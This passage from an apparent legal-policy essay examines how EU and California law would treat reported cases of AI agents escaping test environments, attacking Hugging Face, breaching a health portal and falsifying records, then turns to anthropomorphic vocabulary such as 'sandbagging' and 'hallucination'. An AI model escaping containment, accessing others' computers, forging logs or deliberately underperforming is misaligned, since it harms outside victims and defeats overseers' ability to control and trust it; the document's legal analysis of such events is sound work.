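Its disadvantage is that regulators learn about a dangerous kind of failure only after it has hurt someone. Suppose each escape from a test environment has an independent 1% chance of injuring somebody. After 80 escapes, there is still a 45% chance (0.99^80 ≈ 0.45) that nobody has been hurt and the regulator has received no reports.

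Aviation law has dealt with this problem for decades. The international rules on accident investigation define a "serious incident" as one in which an accident was highly probable, and it differs from an accident only in its result. A near-collision between two airliners on a runway is a serious incident even if nobody is hurt. The AI Act uses the same term for events in which the harm has already occurred. The Code's "near miss" is closer to the aviation meaning, but it carries no comparable reporting duty.

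### Failures inside the developer

The AI Act is also limited because the EU legislature wrote it mainly for products on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The definition of a general-purpose AI model likewise leaves out models used for research before they reach the market. The reason for these exclusions is that a laboratory has to be able to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and a failure in a closed test normally harms nobody outside.

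The agents at OpenAI did not stay in a closed test. The exclusion does not cover testing in "real-world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as temporary testing outside a laboratory to gather data about a system's intended purpose. An accidental attack on another company does not fit that definition well.

The exclusion also depends on which model was running. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI had not released. If Sol was already on the EU market, its part in the attack could come under the Act while the internal model's part did not, even though both models were used in the same test. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* described OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model. The word might be acceptable in ordinary speech, since the agents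 did get out, but under the AI Act the case could depend on whether OpenAI had released the model or was testing it.

The Code goes further than the Act's exclusion suggests. In the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, signatories recognise that they should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before market release. They also promise a safety framework that takes account of models they are developing or using. Under another recital, they should record relevant information before any serious incident occurs, because the evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of one. OpenAI, as a full signatory, has accepted these principles. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, and a recital is a weak basis for a duty to report.

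California's law does require large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, according to the law firm O'Melveny. But the companies write these assessments themselves, and the assessments concern what might happen. A state official could read that the risk of agents escaping was low without learning how often they had already escaped.

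A developer can also break SB 53 by not following its own published framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models. If the group is right, OpenAI could face a penalty of up to a million dollars under SB 53 for the missing assessments, although the attack on Hugging Face did not have to be reported.

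### What the public found out, and how

OpenAI and Hugging Face announced the break-in themselves in July. OpenAI then gave the three investigators access and later disclosed further cases, including six that CBS News covered in September in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. "Unexpected or concerning" is broader than the legal category "critical safety incident". It is not itself a legal category, and OpenAI could decide what to include.

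Other cases came out through the press. Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article, also mentions cases in which systems at Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. SB 53 did not cover those either. The law also does not require outside auditors, so the investigation at OpenAI took place only because the company allowed it.

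Events in Europe are harder to establish because the AI Office has to keep companies' information confidential. It could have received a report about Hugging Face without outsiders knowing. The reporting duty already applied in July, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August.

Data-breach laws did not fill the gap in the Australian case. They usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach. The GDPR, for example, gives that organisation 72 hours to do so after learning of the breach. A government that does not know about a break-in cannot report it, and causing the breach does not by itself oblige the company whose agent broke in to report it.

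OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The request weakens the argument that wider reporting would be unworkable for developers, though large companies can meet new requirements more easily than small competitors can.

### California's lawsuit

State officials then turned to powers that were not specific to AI. In August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and wrote that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and California served one at the end of September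 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, also noted reports of a federal consumer-protection inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

California sued on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older statutes rather than SB 53. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, which in California means something harmful or obstructive that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

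The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and removed protections that it builds into its public products. In the weeks before the attack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also refers to attacks on foreign government databases of sensitive health information, probably including the Australian portal.

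The claim about misleading statements may be easier to prove than the nuisance claim, which press coverage such as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) put in the headline. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. A court can compare those assurances with what the company did without deciding whether the agents schemed or what "rogue" means. In the complaint, the attorney general dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and blames OpenAI's own decisions.

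The complaint uses "loss of control" repeatedly but doesn't define it in its opening account of the case. According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27. The larger figure is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. Under SB 53's definition, the number of reportable losses of control could be zero, while under the literal wording of S. 2938 it would probably be much higher.

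In December 2024, Hugging Face called loss of control a speculative notion without a clear definition. Nineteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked the company. The risk was less speculative than Hugging Face had thought, but the company's complaint that the term lacked a clear definition was reasonable.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes the complaint. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

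### Can older law fill the gaps?

Broad laws have an advantage over AI-specific definitions because they apply to failures nobody has named. A negligence claim asks whether a company took reasonable care, and a consumer-protection claim asks whether it misled people. Neither depends on whether the model was already on the market. The ten counts in Florida's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over harm linked to ChatGPT include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The states could use many of the same legal theories, although Florida's case is about a chatbot's conversations with its users and California's is about agents in a test.

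Older law can also change what a company does next. California is asking for an injunction and abatement, which would require OpenAI to end the alleged danger. A court could order safer testing before anyone is injured.

Computer-misuse law seems the closest match for a break-in, but it fits badly. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires that a person intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. The agents had no authorisation, but they are not legal persons, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors would need a theory connecting the agents' apparent purpose to a human's intention.

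Negligence avoids that problem. OpenAI might reply that it followed normal industry practice. Johnson reports that METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test. But following normal practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios, although most of their competitors had none either. The greater difficulty is that negligence normally requires damage, and American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss. Hugging Face might be able to show enough damage, but it is hard to see who could sue over GPT-6 Astra's weaker research.

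Public nuisance is less predictable. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld liability against former makers of lead paint because they had promoted it for use in homes while knowing the danger. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned an opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson and refused to extend nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product. California's courts are more receptive to nuisance claims, which helps the state, but courts elsewhere could rule differently on the same conduct by a developer.

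The strongest objection to relying on older law is that people can't sue over a failure they don't know about. Australia could not have brought a claim in July over a breach it learned of in September, and California is still trying to find out what the other losses of control were. Lawsuits may also discourage candour, because a company that publishes an incident gives its opponents evidence. Signatories to the Code at least have a recital stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Older law may therefore be good at punishing known failures and preventing repeats, but it is a poor substitute for a duty to report.

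### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a broader definition in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* in 2024. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms resemble the four in the AI Act, but most need not be serious, and breaches of labour and intellectual-property rights also count. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

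Neither definition names a failure mode or binds companies, but the three cases fit these definitions better than they fit the binding texts. "Development" covers a failure inside the laboratory, and "applicable law" includes Australian privacy rules as well as European ones. The attack on Hugging Face was probably an incident, because it must have done some harm to property, even if not serious harm. The Medicare breach was at least a hazard, and an incident if it violated patients' privacy rights. GPT-6 Astra's conduct was arguably a hazard, since unreliable safety research could plausibly contribute to harm later.

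However, "could plausibly lead to" is too broad for a reporting duty with penalties. A single court case invented by an AI model could plausibly lead to a wrong judgment, so a developer might have to report millions of hazards. A legislature could narrow the test to events that came close to serious harm, as aviation law does, or to specific events, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access to an outside computer. The second option would have covered both break-ins without using the phrase "loss of control", but it would not have covered GPT-6 Astra.

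Definitions based on harm also record little about how a failure happened. A database organised by harm might put the Hugging Face attack in the same category as a theft by criminals who used a chatbot to write their code, although the two need different remedies. Companies could instead describe the failure mode in their incident reports. After the attack, METR called for independent investigations into which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether agents had deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If the harm or near miss triggered the duty to report, a company would not have to decide what "deceived" or "colluded" meant before working out whether it had to report.

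## Does the choice of word change what the law does?

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues who labelled parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then treated the label as a sign of what the code could do. Such a researcher, he wrote, "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the main loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it understood something.

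In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) apply his warning to public language about AI. They recommend describing what people use a system for. A journalist might write that a model is "good for" translation rather than "good at" it, because "good at" suggests a skill. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, replied that the difference seemed small.

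The choice of word could make a larger difference in law. If a borrowed word misleads regulators about an AI system, they may impose duties that do not fit the system.

### Words shared between professions

In 1989 Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the idea of a "boundary object", something that different groups share but use in their own ways. They studied a zoology museum in Berkeley, where amateur collectors and professional biologists could work together on the same specimens without agreeing on their purpose. To an amateur, a specimen might preserve a piece of California's wildlife, while to the museum's director it was evidence about evolution.

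Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, argue that psychological words in AI governance are "counterfeit" boundary objects. Each group using such a word believes the others mean the same thing by it, whereas people who share a real boundary object know they use it differently. Suppose a vendor tells a customer that its AI agent "learns", meaning that engineers adjusted the model during training. The customer may think the agent will remember today's mistake and avoid it tomorrow.

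The same confusion can arise between researchers. Apollo Research and the Code of Practice use "sandbagging" for deliberate underperformance on a test. Li and colleagues use it for a model that gives worse answers to prompts with typos or poor grammar, whether or not it does so strategically.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) are more suspicious of the ambiguity. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, they argue that companies and researchers benefit from a word's everyday meaning and can fall back on a narrow technical one when challenged. "Alignment", for instance, suggests harmony with human values, but engineers often measure only how well a model's answers match recorded preferences. LaCroix and colleagues do not claim that speakers always intend to mislead.

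A statutory definition would limit both problems, because everyone applying the statute would have to use that definition. A company could still use the word differently in an advertisement.

### The six-question audit

Lasser-Chere and colleagues think psychological words bring six assumptions about people into documents about AI agents. Their audit checks whether a contract, policy or law contains any of them.

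| Assumption about people | Warning sign in a document about an agent |
|---|---|
| A lasting self gathers experience | The agent "remembers" or has a track record that earns it more trust |
| Behaviour reveals inner states | The agent's "intent" or "values" explain what it does |
| People mature as they develop | A higher test score counts as greater trustworthiness |
| Bodily feelings restrain people | The agent will hesitate or object if an instruction is wrong |
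| Consistent behaviour shows character | The agent gets wider powers because it has behaved well so far |
| Accountability requires understanding | The agent is "responsible", or no named person is |

If the answer to any question is yes, they recommend changing the vocabulary. Their full list has 23 borrowed terms and 14 replacements. "Learning" becomes "parametric updating", "decision" becomes "output selection", and an agent's explanation of its own behaviour becomes a "post-hoc mirage". "Hallucination" is also one of the borrowed terms.

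They claim that behaviour which would be evidence of honesty in a person may not be evidence of it in an agent. They take no position on whether AI systems are conscious.

Parts of the audit are useful even to a company that says its agents "learn" and "remember". A month of paying small invoices correctly does not show that an agent can handle large ones from dishonest suppliers. An agent's account of its own actions is also poor evidence, since the same model produced both. The falsified records in the Hugging Face attack are a good reason to keep logs that agents cannot alter.

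### Bing Chat and the AI Act

In February 2023, days after Microsoft opened Bing Chat to the public, the chatbot produced messages declaring love for a journalist and a wish to "be alive". Microsoft said long conversations could leave the model "confused". The company limited the length of conversations, made the chatbot end them when users mentioned feelings, and added settings for its tone.

Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that Microsoft treated the chatbot like a confused person with a temperament. They suggest that if the company had described the problem as outputs drifting from their expected statistical pattern, it might have thought of other remedies, such as software to detect the drift. They offer the case only as an illustration and accept that they cannot show different words would have led to different decisions. They also concede that limiting conversation length makes engineering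 sense however one describes the problem, which greatly weakens the example.

Lasser-Chere and colleagues use the AI Act as their main example. Article 5(1)(a) concerns systems that "deploy" subliminal techniques or use "purposefully manipulative" ones. They conclude that this wording directs enforcement towards what the system intended.

That seems to be a misreading. The article prohibits selling, putting into service or using such a system, all of which are done by people and companies. It also applies if the technique has the effect of distorting someone's behaviour, even if that was not its objective. But if a chatbot learned in training to keep lonely users talking, although nobody designed it to, its provider could still argue that the technique was not purposeful. Deleting "purposefully" would probably widen the ban.

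They also object to "emotion recognition system", because the Act itself casts doubt on the science behind such systems, and suggest "biometric pattern classification" instead. But a fingerprint lock on an office door also classifies biometric patterns, so that term could extend the ban on emotion recognition at work to ordinary locks. The Act's definition depends on what a system is for, so it covers a camera sold to detect bored employees even if the camera can't detect boredom.

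Their objections to Article 15 are weaker. They treat "lifecycle" as a biographical idea, but engineers also use the word for products such as washing machines. They also criticise "continue to learn", but they accept "learning" as a description of training, and the phrase seems to refer to systems whose training continues after they are sold.

### Experiments on blame and trust

Critics worry that human-like language protects companies. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a company might evade blame by attributing a failure to its AI "agent". Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot, and the tribunal rejected it. Several researchers have tested whether wording affects ordinary readers.

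Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Most participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, written in human-like or plain terms. The human-like version stated that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms. They also answered questions on loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

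With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the two versions on 12 of 13 measures, including blame and loss of control, and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the results on loss of control and the AI's own responsibility were also inconclusive.

Another 97 participants, who read openly alarming articles, became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, so a single reading can change some opinions. But even these articles seem to have had little or no effect on how much people blamed users or developers, so the blame questions may not have been sensitive enough to detect an effect of wording.

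Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, reported that wording affected blame. They gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version Dr. A.I. "made an error", and in the other it was more clearly the company's tool. According to their statistical model, the first version led students with little experience of AI to blame the AI more, and it reduced blame for the company.

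The averages hardly show this. On a scale of 1 to 100, students gave the company 72 for responsibility when the AI was the agent and 69 when it was a tool, a small difference in the opposite direction. They gave the AI 50 and 49, respectively. The reported effects appear only in a statistical model that accounts for experience, and they are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the study needs repeating with more people.

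Epstein, Levine and colleagues found a clearer shift in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), a study that followed Christie's sale of an AI-generated portrait for $432,500. Participants who read about the AI as an agent rather than a tool assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the artist. They divided awards and fines in the same way. The technologist's share of the blame was therefore larger with human-like language, whereas critics of such language fear it will be smaller. Epstein and colleagues note that the two versions also differed in how independently the AI behaved, so the words may not have caused the shift.

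Results on trust are mixed too. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of imaginary products, one of which was described in human-like terms. When asked which they would trust for their own use, participants chose the product with the human-like description 51% of the time, which is consistent with chance. The human-like wording made personal assistants and recommendation systems more popular, but it made one legal tool less popular. Bender and Inie, who later campaigned for plainer language, both worked on this study, but its results on trust give their campaign little support.

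The name for the technology itself may matter more than the names for its failures. In two experiments with 397 and 622 people, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues found that terms such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence" affected how complex people thought a system was and how far they trusted it (*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, 2021).

None of these experiments tested how legislators, judges or regulators work. An official who uses the same misleading word for years might be more affected than somebody who reads one article. But lawyers negotiate over definitions and are used to words having special meanings in statutes.

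### Reasons to keep familiar words

Many duties do not depend on a failure's name. Replacing "hallucination" would not affect a lawyer's duty to avoid citing invented cases, for example.

Familiar words also help people comply. The Code of Practice went back to "loss of control" because stakeholders found it clearer than the substitute. An employee who has to report "hallucinations" knows roughly what to look for, but would need a glossary to report "post-hoc mirages". Lasser-Chere and colleagues accept that companies cannot just abandon terms that already have a legal meaning, and suggest using the new vocabulary internally with a list that links it to the legal terms. The company would then have to maintain two vocabularies, and the links between them could be wrong.

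A replacement term can bring its own metaphor, as "confabulation" did. A mirage is also something a person sees wrongly, so "post-hoc mirage" repeats part of the problem with "hallucination". Lasser-Chere and colleagues acknowledge that another of their terms, "behavioral dispositions", comes from behaviourist psychology. New words may also fail to stop people from attributing human traits to technology, which *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2026) describes as an automatic response that occurs even in people with advanced technical knowledge.

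Ordinary words for behaviour may also be the most accurate available. Investigators wrote that OpenAI's agents had communicated, worked together and falsified records. The term "output selection" would apply equally to an agent that forges a log and one that miscounts words, but a regulator needs to tell them apart. A legal text can also define "deceive" by its effects, as the Code partly does.

Lasser-Chere and colleagues cite company law as a precedent for their reform. Courts once struggled with the idea that a company could intend something. They solved the problem with rules about responsibility, but they kept the psychological words. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), for example, an appeals court accepted that a bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew. The precedent supports giving an old word a legal definition at least as well as it supports replacing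 the word.

### Should a law name the technology?

A technology-neutral law describes conduct or results and does not depend on a particular technique. The GDPR aims to be technology-neutral, according to its recital 15. The EU adopted it in 2016, and eight years later noyb could use it against ChatGPT without waiting for a new law.

Laws that name a technology can become outdated. In 1988 the US Congress protected the privacy of people who rented "video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". When customers sued the streaming service Hulu, it argued that the law did not cover streaming. A federal court disagreed in 2012, relying on the broader words after "tapes". A statute that prohibited only today's jailbreaking techniques could become outdated much sooner.

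But neutral wording can leave people uncertain for decades, which is too long for an AI company that has to design a product this year. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 prohibits exceeding "authorized access" to a computer. Courts disagreed for years about whether this covered people who misused a database they were allowed to open, until the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that it did not.

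Wording that seems neutral may also reflect the technology its drafters knew. Two examples are "mistake" in Article 15(5) of the AI Act and the GDPR's right to correction. Some duties have to be specific, since a rule on marking synthetic images makes sense only for systems that can produce such images.

Legislators can combine the two approaches by putting a lasting duty in the statute and the technical details in a text that is easier to change. The AI Act, for example, lets the Commission amend the amount of computation that makes a model subject to stricter rules. This method gives officials more power and depends on them to keep the details up to date, which can go wrong, as the late standards for high-risk systems show.

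### Two versions of one duty

Suppose a city uses an AI tool to summarise applications for housing benefit. A legislature could require the tool's provider to "prevent hallucinations", or to "state the rate of unsupported claims on specified tasks".

Under the first version, an auditor would have to decide what counts as a hallucination, and whether the word covers a true fact that is not in the applicant's file. If the duty is absolute, a single hallucination breaches it, and probably no provider could comply. If the duty requires only reasonable efforts, the auditor can check whether the provider tested the tool and whether staff review the summaries, but a tool could pass both checks and still make many errors.

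Testing could prove a breach of the absolute duty but not compliance with it. Even if an auditor checked 3,000 statements and found no errors, the tool could still hallucinate in a later one.

The second version gives the auditor a figure to check. The rules would have to describe the task, such as summarising an application of up to 30 pages, and define "unsupported", perhaps as a claim for which two trained readers cannot find a basis in the file. Suppose the provider states a rate of 1.5%. If the auditor checks one claim from each of 2,000 summaries of new applications, about 30 should be unsupported. A count of 60 would be very unlikely to occur by chance, since the standard deviation is about 5.4. The auditor would then need to find out whether the new applications were harder or the stated rate was wrong.

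A tool can be bad even if its stated figure is correct. The provider could comply by stating a rate of 15%, much as an employer in New York City can publish a poor bias ratio and keep using its software. If the provider could choose the tasks, it would choose easy ones. The measure also wouldn't count omissions, such as leaving out an applicant's disability. It would count invented sources and misattributed quotations, but not flattery, which Li and colleagues also classify as hallucination.

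The two versions differ in both the verb and the object, and each change has its own effect.

| | "Hallucinations", undefined | "Unsupported claims on specified tasks" |
|---|---|---|
| "Prevent" | The auditor must decide what counts, and one error may be a breach | The auditor can count errors, but one is still a breach |
| "State the rate of" | The provider can choose a flattering measure | The auditor can repeat the test and compare the results |

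A legislature could keep the word "hallucination" and define it as a claim that the source does not support. The auditor would run the same test as under the second version. To make the provider improve a poor tool, the law would also need a maximum rate of unsupported claims and a separate count of important facts left out. The legislature or a regulator would have to set that maximum for each use, because a rate that is tolerable in summaries of restaurant reviews could cause benefit applicants to lose their homes.
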